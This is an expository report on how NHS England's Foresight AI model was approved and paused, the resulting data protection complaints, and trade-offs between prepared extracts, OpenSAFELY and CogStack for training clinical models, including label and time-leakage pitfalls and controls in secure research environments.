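The researchers got access through CVD-COVID-UK, a consortium run by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, which is part of HDR UK. The consortium was for studying COVID-19 and heart disease, and later covered other conditions. NHS Digital signed a single data sharing agreement with the consortium, and individual studies then joined under it.

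*Medical Records* (Merron, 2025), a health minister's written answer to a parliamentary question, describes how the agreement worked and who reviewed it. The universities that controlled the data under the agreement could admit a project if the consortium's oversight committee approved it. NHS Digital's independent advisers reviewed the agreement on eight dates between June 2020 and November 2022. The Professional Advisory Group, which includes members from the BMA and the RCGP, advised on it in June 2020 and July 2021. Neither the independent advisers nor their successor, the Advisory Group for Data, reviewed individual projects.

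By April 2025, the list had grown to 71 projects. Most had a specific question, such as how COVID-19 affected patients having heart surgery. Foresight was number 78 in the consortium's numbering, which has gaps.

Each project needed approval from NHS England's representative as well as from the committee as a whole, according to *NHS* (Merron, 2025), an answer from ten days earlier. NHS England says that members of the public also took part in approving projects. Foresight was therefore reviewed, but not by advisers independent of both the consortium and NHS England.

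An umbrella agreement made sense in 2020 because dozens of teams had urgent questions about the same data, and separate applications would have made advisers examine the same security arrangements repeatedly. According to the consortium's rules, as quoted by medConfidential, the average wait for a decision was one month. But the advisers could judge only the kinds of study they knew about. medConfidential says Foresight began in 2023, two years after the GPs' representatives last advised on the agreement.

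NHS England had a later opportunity to mention the AI model in February 2024, when it told the Advisory Group for Data that it had approved an amendment to the agreement. medConfidential searched the published minutes and found no mention of the model.

### From the announcement to the pause

The May announcement emphasised benefits to patients. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* opens with the hope that the model could find opportunities for early treatment that might save lives. medConfidential later complained that the publicity barely mentioned the COVID-19 limit until people objected. However, the limit was public from the start, and Digital Health News' *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) reported it on 8 May. Still, people who saw only the opening of the announcement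 would have had little reason to think Foresight was a COVID-19 study.

NHS England gave the Advisory Group for Data an update on 15 May. On 29 May, the Joint GP IT Committee, which represents the BMA and the RCGP on technology, emailed NHS England to recommend that it refer itself to the ICO and pause the project in the meantime. NHS England paused the project the same day.

Its data protection officer then began to review how the SDE had shared the data. The 5 June minutes in NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025) show that NHS England had also told the consortium not to start new projects under the agreement. It promised to work with the committee to make such projects more visible. The pause applied only to Foresight. Merron's list still showed 61 other projects as live and the remaining nine as complete.

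### Purpose, security and notice

NHS England defended the project largely on security grounds. It said that only approved researchers could use the data, that they worked inside the SDE, and that NHS staff checked results before release (Digital Health News, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but could see neither the data nor the model. Ellershaw and colleagues add that the companies had no influence over the research questions, and that the same agreement required the model and its predictions to stay in the SDE.

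These protections are substantial, but they did not answer the GPs' main complaint. David Wrigley, deputy chair of the BMA's GP committee for England, said in Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* that GPs had not known that COVID-19 research data was being used to train Foresight. They were therefore unsure whether NHS England had followed the correct process or respected patients' expectations. The RCGP wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). Its chair, Kamila Hawthorne, accepted that AI could improve care and reduce GPs' workload, but warned that losing patients' trust would undermine those gains.

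NHS England's more relevant reply was that the GPs' own advisory group had reviewed the agreement. The group had done so, but years earlier and without a description of Foresight. In its published procedure, as quoted by medConfidential, NHS England promises that the advisory group will review any "application" that includes GP data. NHS England kept that promise in 2020 and 2021 if the umbrella agreement was the application, but not if each new project counts as one.

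The narrower reading matches how NHS England had run the agreement for years. But it would make the promise worth very little to GPs, because a consortium could add any number of projects after a single review. GPs had no veto over NHS England's copy of the pandemic data, so consultation was their main chance to object.

### The complaints to the Information Commissioner

medConfidential took the case to the ICO on 6 July 2025. Its complaint, medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), argues that the approval process broke promises to patients as well as to GPs. For example, NHS England publishes a register of data uses so that people can see who receives data and why. According to medConfidential, the register listed the umbrella agreement, with 49 linked datasets, but not Foresight. Anyone looking for the model had to know about the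 British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre's own website.

The complaint also disputes the description of the data. NHS England's register calls such data anonymised, while the ICO treats pseudonymised data as personal. medConfidential adds that if Foresight was not pandemic research, NHS England could not rely on the pandemic exception to include people who had registered a national data opt-out. It also objects that the researchers had not assessed whether the model itself contained personal data, a risk that depends on how much a model memorises.

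medConfidential's argument about who made the decisions is less convincing. The agreement names 16 universities as data controllers and HDR UK only as the applicant. medConfidential contends that HDR UK was in practice a controller too, because its staff ran the approval process. But Merron's account gives NHS England's representative the power to block any project. That makes it hard to hold HDR UK solely responsible, and also hard for NHS England to treat Foresight as someone else's decision.

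The outcome of the ICO's investigation is known only from medConfidential, which is a party to the dispute and says the investigation report does not seem to be public. Its 2026 post *The Adolescent Health Study*, which is mainly about another project, says the ICO was already investigating a complaint from the BMA when medConfidential briefed it. According to the post, the ICO found that NHS England was the data controller and HDR UK was not, and accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a COVID-19 project. The post says the ICO also found that the team had not followed NHS England's rules, but it does not explain how these findings fit together.

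The ICO itself has published much less. ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry dated 26 September 2025 in its log of information requests, concerns a request for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight. The ICO withheld part of the information, and the entry contains no findings.

If medConfidential's account is right, the ICO's conclusion supports NHS England's position on data protection law but does not show that NHS England kept its promise to consult GPs.

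### A preprint without results

In August 2026, the team published a preprint about its model, Foresight-E. According to the passage that medConfidential quotes, the researchers had trained several versions before the pause, including one on the full training dataset. They had used the model to predict direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes for a test set and had begun to measure the predictions' accuracy. But the results "had not yet been requested for export" from the SDE, so NHS England's staff had not checked them for release. The preprint therefore describes the model and the methods but cannot report the model's performance.

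The slides set out a demanding evaluation. The team planned to measure whether the model ranked higher-risk patients above lower-risk ones, and whether its percentages matched how often events occurred. They also planned to compare results by age, sex and ethnicity, and to test Foresight against a much simpler statistical model that ignores the order of events. Without the results, outsiders can't tell whether Foresight, with its 243 million weights, predicted illness any better than the simple model, or whether using data on the whole population made its predictions fairer.

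medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) gives the team three options: produce the checked results, admit that the 2025 publicity had no basis, or admit to having ignored the Five Safes. A more innocent explanation is that much of the announcement described what the researchers hoped the model could do, which needed no exported results. NHS England's case study is harder to defend because it says that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", although no checked evidence of those benefits had left the SDE. The word "potential" softens the claim, but readers could still easily mistake it for a finding.

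medConfidential also cites the preprint as evidence that HDR UK controlled access to the data. The preprint credits one author with coordinating approvals and directs people who want the data to an HDR UK email address. Both details fit an organisation that handled applications, and neither shows that it could approve them alone.

As of December 2026, Foresight is still paused. medConfidential says the team has not submitted the project to the Advisory Group for Data, and understands that the model remains in a locked folder inside the SDE. The February 2026 Directions do not solve the problem because they cover only participants in approved studies, and Foresight used the records of almost everyone in England.

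### What a review of the project could have changed

NHS England's handling of the consortium's last eight proposals gives some idea of what an independent review would have done. The consortium was already considering them when NHS England stopped new projects, so NHS England sent them to the Advisory Group for Data. On 12 June 2025, the group considered whether each one fitted the COVID-19 purpose of the GP data. NHS England's minutes show that the group supported four and did not support the other four. medConfidential wrongly says in its complaint that most failed.

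The consortium then revised its proposals, and the group looked at two of them again on 23 October. According to NHS England's minutes, the group was now satisfied with both, though too few members attended for a quorum.

| Proposed study | Advice in June 2025 | Position in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease and cancer in people with severe mental illness | Supported | No further review needed |
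| Care for patients with an irregular heartbeat | Supported | No further review needed |
| Effects of the pandemic on stroke and dementia | Supported, with a request to focus on COVID-19 | No further review needed |
| Heart attack care for people with kidney disease and frailty | Supported, without the references to future research | No further review needed |
| Emergency visits for dental problems | Not supported: COVID-19 not central enough | Supported after revision |
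| Hospital and ambulance use in the last year of life | Not supported: purpose too broad | Supported after revision |
| Statins and anticoagulants for stroke survivors | Not supported: COVID-19 not central enough | Could return if sufficiently revised |
| Simulation of aortic disease detection | Not supported: COVID-19 only an addition to a wider project | Could return if sufficiently revised |

The group's objections resembled those the GPs had raised about Foresight. It also found that none of the eight proposals made clear which datasets the researchers would use. The consortium's committee had not yet finished its own review, so it might have caught some of these faults. Even so, the results suggest that the umbrella process let proposals with a weak link to COVID-19 reach a late stage, and that an outside review could often fix this without ending the study.

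The June minutes also include advice that would have applied directly to Foresight. The group asked whether any of the eight projects would use AI. It advised that applications should be open about any plan to create a model, and that the data controller should know how people would use the model's outputs after the project ended. It also warned that the training data would not be readily available once the programme closed, making the work hard to repeat.

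Foresight might have fared worse than these studies. A team studying dental emergencies can narrow its question to the pandemic, but a model that learns from every kind of medical event remains general-purpose even if its developers test it only on COVID-19 outcomes. The advisers might have accepted those tests as enough, asked for a smaller model, or told the team to wait for a broader Direction.

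The independent advisers and the GPs' representatives should have reviewed the Foresight project itself before training began. They needed to say whether training a general-purpose model on pandemic data counts as COVID-19 research if the researchers evaluate it on COVID-19 outcomes. Their advice would not have bound NHS England, and they might have disagreed with each other. But NHS England would have learned of the objection while the team could still change its plans, rather than after the team had trained the model and ministers had praised it.

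The SDE could not have shown whether the training was permitted, however well it worked. Its controls determine who can reach the records and what can leave. The same researchers could run the same code on the same records for a permitted purpose or a forbidden one, and the system's logs would be identical. Keeping the model inside the SDE limits the harm if the permission was wrong, but it does not make the training permissible.

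## Choosing between prepared extracts and source-connected records

The national Foresight model was trained on coded records that NHS England had already collected, pseudonymised and linked. These records cover almost everyone in England but contain little detail about each person. An earlier version used the same general approach but was trained on notes that staff had typed at two London NHS trusts, which gave a detailed record of those trusts' patients.

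Every team that trains a model on patient records has to choose, in some form, between a prepared extract, which staff copy and tidy first, and a source-connected environment, where the team sends its code to the records. The choice affects privacy, and it also helps determine which patients the model counts as ill and whether its predictions remain accurate in a clinic.

### How staff build a prepared extract

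NHS England's SDE, SAIL in Wales, the Scottish safe havens and the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), which supplies UK GP data for research, all work mainly with prepared data, though their methods differ in detail. *The health informatics centre* (Ward, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps at the regional safe haven in Dundee, which had 175 active projects at the time of writing.

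NHS bodies send identifiable records to Dundee over an encrypted connection. Approved staff store the records on secure servers, check their quality and make small changes, such as putting dates into one format. A linkage team then joins each person's records using the community health index number. For each approved project, staff select the records it needs, replace the identifiers with pseudonyms and put the extract in a separate workspace. The researchers see only this extract, which stays the same until staff refresh it.

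Staff in Dundee have also converted some datasets to the OMOP common data model, a standard set of tables and codes used internationally. This lets a team run the same analysis on data from several places. Conversion is another step where someone decides what a local entry means.

Preparing images takes more work. The Scottish brain-scan dataset that Camilleri and colleagues used to predict dementia exceeds 185 terabytes. Staff had to copy scans from a preparation area to a research area with limited storage, which slowed delivery. This was one reason the researchers studied roughly equal numbers of people with and without dementia. Two others were that they had limited computing power at first and that many algorithms learn better from balanced groups.

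Fewer than 6% of the people with an MRI scan had a record of dementia, but after the team balanced the groups, 53% of the final MRI group did. A model trained on that group would greatly overestimate the risk of dementia for ordinary patients unless the team corrected for the difference.

### How OpenSAFELY runs a study

With OpenSAFELY, researchers write their code first and then send it to the records. The platform runs in the data centres of TPP and Optum (formerly EMIS), the two main suppliers of GP software in England. Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenSAFELY* that it covers more than 99% of the population.

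The supplier first makes a pseudonymised database from the GP records, leaving out free text. TPP rebuilds its database every week. OpenSAFELY also imports pseudonymised records of hospital admissions, deaths and other events, and matches them to GP patients using a pseudonymised NHS number. It therefore queries a recent copy that stays in the supplier's data centre, not the live record.

Suppose the researchers building the stroke model wanted a table of each patient's latest blood pressure and any diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat. They would describe the table in ehrQL, a query language that the OpenSAFELY team designed for health records. The description would refer to codelists, which list every clinical code that counts as a given condition. The software would then generate dummy data, a table of invented patients with the same columns as the real one. The researchers would write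 their analysis in R, Python or Stata and correct it until it ran on the dummy table.

Next, the team would store the code on GitHub, a website for sharing and tracking code, and submit a job. OpenSAFELY packages the code with the software it needs and runs it in the supplier's data centre, where the code builds the real table. The team then connects to a separate server and sees only summary results and error logs. Trained checkers must approve anything the team wants to take out.

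Every job appears on a public website. For example, OpenSAFELY lists a University of Manchester job that started at 17:15 on 27 April 2026 and was part of a project to identify pregnancies in patient records. Researchers can keep their code private while they develop an analysis, but must publish it when they share their results or within 12 months of running it on real data, whichever comes first.

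A few people can still see individual records. According to OpenSAFELY's *Security* page, these are certain staff at the suppliers and a small number of platform developers at the University of Oxford, who work under contract to NHS England. The developers can access pseudonymised records to maintain the system, and can access study datasets to check data quality and fix problems. GPs remain the controllers of their own records, but NHS England is the controller of the imported records, the study datasets and the results.

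The Bennett Institute (2025) says it does not give researchers pseudonymised extracts, even inside a secure environment, because people can often be identified from such records. This caution has won over the BMA, the RCGP and medConfidential, which all objected to earlier plans for national GP data but wrote to the Secretary of State in support of OpenSAFELY.

However, researchers cannot always use the whole platform. OpenSAFELY (2024) reported that the EMIS half was closed while NHS England and the supplier negotiated formal agreements. In January 2026 research access to that half was still closed, or closed again, because the two had not agreed on funding. A study limited to TPP practices covers far fewer people than the platform's headline figure.

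NHS England also limits who can join the pilot for research beyond COVID-19. According to its *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform*, applications were open from 23 February to 30 April 2026. Applicants had to plan to start before March 2027 and show that they had funding or would secure it, because users pay NHS England (Bennett Institute, *OpenSAFELY news*, 2026).

### Hospital notes and the first Foresight model

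Neither OpenSAFELY nor the national Foresight dataset includes doctors' notes. CogStack, a platform used at three London NHS trusts, was built to process them. *Natural language processing data services for healthcare providers* (Au Yeung, Shek and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a data lake, a large store that collects documents from several record systems. CogStack is close to the live record, but it too works from a copy.

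A program called MedCAT then turns the text into codes. If one doctor writes "AF" and another writes "atrial fibrillation", MedCAT should give both the same code. It must also recognise when a clinician has ruled out a disease, or when it is the patient's mother who has it. Clinicians at the hospitals train the program by marking up real notes, because they know the local abbreviations. By late 2024 they had made 26,086 annotations covering 556 clinical concepts.

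A single mention of a condition in a record may not mean that the patient has it. Someone whose blood pressure rose once from anxiety does not necessarily have chronic high blood pressure. The team therefore decides how many mentions are enough, and clinicians check the results against full records. Changing the threshold would change how many of a hospital's patients are counted as having high blood pressure.

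The hospital version of Foresight learned from these codes. *Foresight—a generative pretrained transformer for modelling of patient timelines using electronic health records* (Kraljevic, Bean and colleagues, 2024) started with 18.4 million documents on 1.46 million patients at King's College Hospital, 15 million documents on 27,929 patients with serious mental illness at South London and Maudsley, and a public American dataset. After processing, the King's data contained timelines for about 747,000 patients.

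In a test on notes from King's, about 95% of the concepts MedCAT extracted were correct, but it found only about 81% of the concepts human annotators had marked. The researchers then removed every concept that appeared fewer than 100 times in a dataset, partly because a rare disease could identify a patient. As a result, Foresight could not learn about those diseases, a gap the national project's researchers hoped to fill.

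When the model made ten predictions of a patient's next new disorder, at least one was right 68% of the time at King's and 76% at the Maudsley. The researchers counted a prediction as right if the disorder appeared within 30 days. They allowed this margin because doctors may diagnose a disease late or record events out of order.

Kraljevic and colleagues warn against using this version to guide care. It learned what doctors did in the past, including practices that guidelines may no longer recommend. Its training data also included too few people with mild or early illness, since GPs treat many of them without sending them to hospital. The national data covers many more of these people but contains much less about each one. Richard Dobson, who worked on both versions, called the national data "broad but shallow" in King's College London's announcement, and hoped to add notes, blood tests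 and scans.

### Who counts as having diabetes

Before a model can learn to predict diabetes, someone must decide which patients have it. A diagnosis code is the obvious evidence, but prescriptions and blood tests can identify patients whose doctors never entered one. The usual blood test, HbA1c, reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. A result of 48 mmol/mol or more is in the diabetes range.

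The table applies three rules to five invented patients.

| Patient | Diagnosis code only | Code or diabetes drug | Code, drug or one high HbA1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a code, takes metformin, HbA1c 60 | Case | Case | Case |
| Takes metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, HbA1c 36 | Not a case | Case | Case |
| Has no code or drug, HbA1c 52 | Not a case | Not a case | Case |
| Has an old code, has since lost weight, HbA1c now 41 | Case | Case | Case |
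| Has no code, drug or test | Not a case | Not a case | Not a case |

The number of cases rises from two to four without any change in the patients' health. The second rule wrongly includes a woman who takes a common diabetes drug for another condition. The third also includes someone who may have undiagnosed diabetes, though doctors would usually confirm a single high result before diagnosing diabetes. All three rules count the untested patient as healthy, although nobody knows whether that is true.

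*The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the health records of 186,449 UK Biobank participants with blood tests taken when they joined. UK Biobank did these tests whether or not a doctor thought they were needed. Of the people with HbA1c in the diabetes range, 19% had no earlier record of diabetes or its treatment. The figure was 32% for reduced kidney function and 62% for anaemia.

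Having a record was also linked to recent testing. Among people in the diabetes range, 99% of those who had taken an HbA1c test in the previous year already had a record, compared with 39% of the others. This is partly because doctors keep testing patients they have already diagnosed. A model trained on recorded diagnoses can therefore learn to recognise people under medical care instead of people with high blood sugar.

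Jeong and colleagues then trained models on the same inputs, using either recorded diagnoses or blood test results as labels. They used each model to select the 10% of people without a recorded diagnosis who seemed most in need of a test. Across the three conditions, the models trained on diagnoses found 23–29% fewer people with abnormal results than those trained on blood tests. These results depend on a single test per person, and an abnormal value can return to normal. Of 23 people in the diabetes range who still had no diagnosis and later took another test, only 43% were still in that range.

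A team that tested its model against later diagnosis codes could easily miss the problem. For anaemia, the model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst of those compared at finding people who already had low haemoglobin, so the team would choose the wrong model for finding untreated patients.

If a prepared extract has only a column marked "diabetes: yes or no", researchers cannot try another way of defining diabetes. Even a full set of codes helps only if it comes from the right sources. Camilleri and colleagues had no GP records, so they identified dementia from hospital, death and prescription records and treated everyone else as a comparison patient. They acknowledge that hospital and death records miss some people with dementia. A diabetes label built from the same sources would miss people who controlled the disease through diet and had never been admitted to hospital.

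In OpenSAFELY, the team could write all three diabetes rules, run them on the same patients and publish the counts. But when the rules gave different results for a patient, the team could not open that patient's record to find out why.

### What each design gains and loses

The table compares the designs on eight points that affect an AI project. In practice, prepared extracts vary a good deal between environments.

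| | Prepared extract | OpenSAFELY | CogStack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a variable | Depends on the notes staff kept during preparation | Code shows every step after the supplier's preparation | Codes come from text, with some errors |
| Freshness | Fixed until the next refresh | TPP's GP data rebuilt weekly; other sources vary | Depends on the hospital's feeds |
| Missing data | Cleaning may hide why a value is absent | Researchers can count gaps but not inspect patients | Notes fill some gaps, but care elsewhere may be missing |
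| Text and images | Available in some safe havens | No free text, and no scans among its listed sources | Free text |
| Copies | A central copy, plus one for each project | A database at each supplier, plus study datasets kept there | A store beside the hospital's record systems |
| Corrections | Arrive at the next refresh | Reach TPP's database at the next rebuild | Arrive with updated documents |
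| Repeating a study | Possible on identical data if staff keep the extract | Same code and software, but the data may have changed | Needs the same notes and the same version of MedCAT |
| What researchers see | Pseudonymised individual records | Summary results and logs | Text or codes, depending on their role |

Regularly updated data makes a study harder to repeat exactly. When a GP corrects an old diagnosis, TPP's next weekly rebuild includes the correction, so the same code may produce a slightly different result. Keeping an extract avoids this but also preserves the mistake. Nab and colleagues cite a project that repeated 150 health database studies and closely reproduced most of them on updated data. In one case, however, changes to the source data produced an older and sicker group of patients.

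OpenSAFELY has a clearer advantage in sharing code. All 59 completed papers that Nab and colleagues counted in January 2024 had published their code, compared with fewer than 0.5% of papers in a wider review of medical research. Published code often fails to run on another computer, so the platform also keeps old versions of the software. However, the NHS dictionary of medicines is updated weekly, so an old codelist may miss a newly coded drug, a problem Nab and colleagues call "codelist rot".

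When an opt-out takes effect also depends on the design. If someone opts out after staff have built an extract, their record stays in it until staff remove the record or build a new extract. When a project's code runs, OpenSAFELY checks whether the project has permission to include people with a national data opt-out, so a new choice can take effect once the platform receives it. At King's and the Maudsley, patients can opt out of the research databases that supplied Foresight. In every design, deleting a patient's record does not change a model already trained on it.

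Researchers need to know why data is missing, which a tidy table may not show. Honeyford, Expert and colleagues (2022) warn in *Challenges and recommendations for high quality research using electronic health records* that values may be missing for a reason, and that filling the gaps with estimates can bias the results. For example, a GP may not order an HbA1c test because the patient seems healthy, or because the patient never visits. If staff replace both blanks with the average result, the model can't take into account that nobody ordered the test.

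### Why a model can fail on live records

A hospital record is more complete after a patient has gone home, when it includes every laboratory result and the final diagnosis. According to *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025), a guide to building hospital prediction models, coders typically enter diagnosis codes after discharge, for payment. The codes do not show when a doctor made the diagnosis. If staff preparing an extract give a code the admission date, a model can learn from a diagnosis that no doctor had yet made.

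*EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps two times for each event: when it happened and when staff could first see it. In one American record, nurses took a blood sample about 40 hours after the patient arrived, and the result appeared 8 hours later. A model making a prediction at 44 hours must not use that result, although a prepared extract might list it at 40 hours. In a sample of American hospital records, 71% of timed events became available later than they happened.

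The researchers then tested how much this matters for predicting a proxy for death. They measured the models by AUROC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Data used for training | Data used for testing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Backdated diagnoses | Backdated diagnoses | 0.965 |
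| Backdated diagnoses | Only what was available at the time | 0.642 |
| Only what was available at the time | Only what was available at the time | 0.829 |

A team that tested its model on the same backdated extract would believe the model was nearly perfect. On records resembling those a doctor would have at the time, it did much worse than a model trained without the future information. More data prepared in the same way would not fix this error. The experiment used past records, so it shows what could go wrong in live use but does not measure a failure on a ward. The size of the drop would differ for other tasks.

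The diabetes study shows the same problem over a longer period. Of the participants whose diabetes was first recorded in the year after they joined UK Biobank, 48% already had HbA1c in the diabetes range when they joined. A model that appeared to predict new diabetes would often be predicting when a doctor would notice it. That might help a clinic plan appointments, but the developers should not describe it as predicting who will become ill.

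Cleaning can cause other mismatches. Staff may remove impossible values, merge duplicates and convert units, but the live system will keep producing the same problems. A hospital that uses the model must apply the same cleaning, in the same order, using only the information it has at that moment. Diseases and treatments also change. Kraljevic and colleagues give the example of a patient with an upper respiratory tract infection, for whom forecasts based on years when flu was dominant would be misleading once COVID-19 became dominant.

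A source-connected environment doesn't remove this risk. OpenSAFELY's weekly database is more up to date than most extracts, but it includes later corrections to old entries, so the GP history it now shows for 2022 may differ from what a GP saw in 2022. To test a model fairly, researchers need to know when each entry was added or changed, as well as the date of the event. The best final test is to run the model on new records, withhold its predictions from doctors, and compare them with what happens.

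### Developing a model without seeing the data

Honeyford and colleagues argue that researchers using health records usually have to explore the data before they can choose their variables. An ordinary TRE lets them do this. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* describes "largely unrestricted freedom" to work with the data, with limits that apply mainly when a model is released.

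If some HbA1c results are in the older percentage units, in which 48 mmol/mol is about 6.5%, a researcher who plots an extract will notice a strange group of values around 7 and convert them. OpenSAFELY's dummy data would not reveal the problem unless someone had included it. A researcher using OpenSAFELY could ask for a summary of the real values, but would first have to suspect a problem.

Neural networks make the difficulty worse. Nab and colleagues explain that the dummy data does not reproduce the relationships between real variables and cannot show whether a study is feasible. Training on it shows whether the code runs, but almost nothing about whether the network will learn. The team can send code that tries many settings on the real data and returns a table of scores. But if the model gives a healthy person a very high risk, the team cannot read that person's history to find the cause.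 Nab and colleagues accept that this can slow problem-solving.

Supporters see these limits as an advantage because researchers who cannot browse the data must plan their questions and have fewer chances to search through many results for one that looks interesting. Engineers at a workshop recorded in RSE TRE Community's *Sight unseen* (2023) made the same point and thought hiding the data might increase trust. Some of them doubted that hiding it was necessary when TREs already held anonymised data, and noted that this approach would not suit every type of data.

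The argument about planning is weaker for machine learning, where trying many models is part of the method. Developers guard against lucky results by setting aside some patients' records for a final test. That test loses its value if they check the score after every change and keep adjusting the model. OpenSAFELY's public log could help outsiders detect this, because they can see how many jobs a team ran and can later read the code to find out which ones used the test records. Few ordinary TREs offer anything similar.

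For the stroke model, which has a fixed outcome and a list of coded predictors, OpenSAFELY is a reasonable choice if its rules allow the team to export what it needs. A model that reads notes or scans needs a hospital system or a safe haven that holds them. A team still deciding what to predict would do better to explore a small extract first, then finalise its analysis code and test it on fresh records in a source-connected environment. ehrQL can work in other settings, which would make the move easier, but the team would still have to check that each clinical code meant the same thing in both places.

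### What researchers need to know about the data

For a prepared extract, staff should record where each variable came from, which codes and thresholds define it, and what they removed, merged or estimated. They should keep the date of each event, the date it entered the record and the date of the extract. They should also state when they last applied corrections and opt-outs. A researcher who doubts a diabetes label can then trace it to a prescription or a blood test, or ask someone with access to do so.

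Source-connected records are feasible at scale. Yang and colleagues converted 846 million events from three American datasets and linked them to their source rows, whereas a published OMOP conversion of a small sample from one of those datasets had no field for the source row. The links also help staff find mistakes. When the researchers deliberately introduced 28 faults, their checks found all of them, but found only 13 when the researchers left out the checks that compared different stages of the data. Someone who inspects only the finished table may therefore miss more than half of such errors.

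OpenSAFELY already publishes most of what happens after a researcher's query begins. The gap in what is published comes earlier, when the supplier turns the full GP record into the research database. Nab and colleagues say this step is beyond researchers' control, and suggest keeping it as small as possible so that more of the work happens in public code. The supplier should publish what it leaves out and when its rules change. Each study should also report the date of the database it used and whether both suppliers' records were available.

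A CogStack project should report which version of MedCAT it used, how many mentions of a condition count as a diagnosis, and how often MedCAT errs on each important condition. An overall accuracy figure is not enough, because MedCAT may recognise diabetes very well and still miss most mentions of a rarer disease that the project's model is meant to predict.

Approval rules require little information about data quality. The data test in the Five Safes framework is whether patients could be identified, so an extract can pass with a badly defined diabetes column. Honeyford and colleagues found that data dictionaries usually describe each field's type, source and links to other fields. In their experience, the dictionaries seldom cover data quality, plausible values or clinical meaning. The researchers want access committees to ask applicants how they will check the data, and to include members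 with the statistical and clinical knowledge to judge the answer.

OpenSAFELY's requirement to publish code is stricter, but it applies to researchers, not to the supplier who prepares the data. NHS England could close both gaps by requiring a record of the preparation whenever data is supplied for AI training. The staff who build the extracts and databases would do most of this work, because researchers often cannot reconstruct what happened to the data before they received it.

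## Controlling people, software and data movement in the environment

Once the stroke team has its approvals and a suitable dataset, the environment's operator has to give the team access while keeping the records inside. The operator checks who each person is, confines them to one workspace, logs what they do and inspects the files they move. UK Biobank had most of these controls in April 2026, when sellers in China offered its participants' data online, but it did not check the files that researchers took out.

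### Registering researchers and checking who logs in

Operators usually want an institution to take responsibility for each researcher, because they can still audit or ban a university after a student has left. According to a report by its Oversight Committee, UK Biobank requires an institution to have a track record of health research and not to be in a country under UK, US or EU sanctions (UK Biobank, 2026). Staff check each researcher's background and affiliation, and run their names through sanctions-checking software. The institution then signs a Material Transfer Agreement, a three-year contract on fixed terms that forbids it from passing the data to anyone else. Researchers must also complete training, including a course on confidentiality, before they can use the platform.

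After that, UK Biobank relies heavily on institutions' own reports. Each year, institutions confirm that everyone with access is registered and that the institution is keeping to its contract. UK Biobank also compares published papers with the approved project and checks that the authors include the registered researchers. These checks can identify a team that studied a disease outside its approved project, but not someone who misused the data and published nothing.

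A password shows only that the person logging in knows it. Multi-factor authentication asks for further proof, such as a code sent to the researcher's phone. It was added to UK Biobank's platform after alerts about suspicious activity. It stops a stranger with a stolen password, but a researcher who lends an account can pass on the code as well. Lending is much harder in a supervised room like the one in Belfast. An operator with remote users can look for logins from unfamiliar places or devices. It can also register new team members quickly, so a student who joins mid-project has less reason to borrow a colleague's account.

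### Inside the workspace

Each project normally has its own workspace. Kavianpour and colleagues found that operators forbid teams from combining data across projects. Operators also give the same patient a different pseudonym in each project, which makes it impractical to match the rows. If data leaks, they can also use the pseudonyms to identify which project it came from.

An open internet connection would let users email records out or upload them to a file-sharing site, so operators block the connection or allow only a few approved addresses. Many also stop users copying text from the remote desktop to their own computer. Users can still photograph the screen, but copying the records of half a million people that way would take a very long time.

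Logs can record who logged in, which files they opened and what they tried to remove, but they help only if someone reads them in time. UK Biobank's platform provider flagged unusual downloads only after they had happened. After the incident, UK Biobank had to obtain archived logs going back to mid-2024, and its committee warned that these might be incomplete.

None of the operators that Kavianpour and colleagues interviewed for their 2022 study had had a breach they needed to report to a regulator. Two mentioned lapses, such as researchers asking to export data that the rules did not allow. Another described a field for hospital names that contained some private addresses, which researchers saw inside the environment before staff withdrew and replaced the data. This record is reassuring, but operators can report only the breaches they detect.

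### Moving files through the airlock

The stroke team may want to bring in a list of clinical codes, a script or a table of local air pollution. Staff need to know that the team is allowed to use the file, that it contains no malicious software, and that it will not make patients easier to identify. A table of pollution by postcode, for example, could reveal roughly where each patient lives once the team joins it to the records.

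Four of the 22 people that Kavianpour and colleagues interviewed said their TREs explicitly measured the risk of re-identification when data came in for a project. One TRE had an outside organisation calculate *k*, the smallest number of people who share any combination of identifying characteristics. If *k* is 4, everyone in the dataset matches at least three others on those characteristics. Grouping patients into wider age bands raises *k* but leaves a stroke model less precise ages to learn from.

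Staff review the files that the team wants to take out, sometimes with the organisation that supplied the data. They apply disclosure rules to tables and graphs, and look for individual records hidden in documents or code.

Researchers often ask to export source code, and 14 of the 19 TREs in the interviews let them. Kavianpour and colleagues recommend writing software outside the environment and bringing it in to test, so that researchers never need to export it. AI developers can do this with the code that defines and trains a network, but not with the trained weights, which exist only once the code has run on patients' records.

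### What AI projects bring with them

Many AI teams start with a model pre-trained on other data and adjust it using patient records. This saves computing time, but the team has to import a file of the model's weights, which staff can't check by eye. Some common file formats can also carry code that runs when a researcher opens the model. Operators can insist on formats that store only the weights, and they can record where the file came from and what its licence allows. The Foresight team avoided most of these problems by training its model from scratch.

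Software libraries cause more routine trouble. A typical project uses dozens of packages, many of which depend on others, and researchers normally download them from public websites as they work. Kavianpour and colleagues report that TREs struggled to meet newer demands, including the freedom to install packages and a connection to code-sharing sites such as GitHub. The operator can keep an internal copy of approved packages for researchers to install without an internet connection, but they may have to wait for a new version or an unusual package.

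Before the incident, UK Biobank told researchers in its guidance, *How can I transition my project from using UKB downloaded data to using the UKB-RAP?*, that they could upload "all data" to the Research Analysis Platform. It has since promised controls on uploads from untrusted sources.

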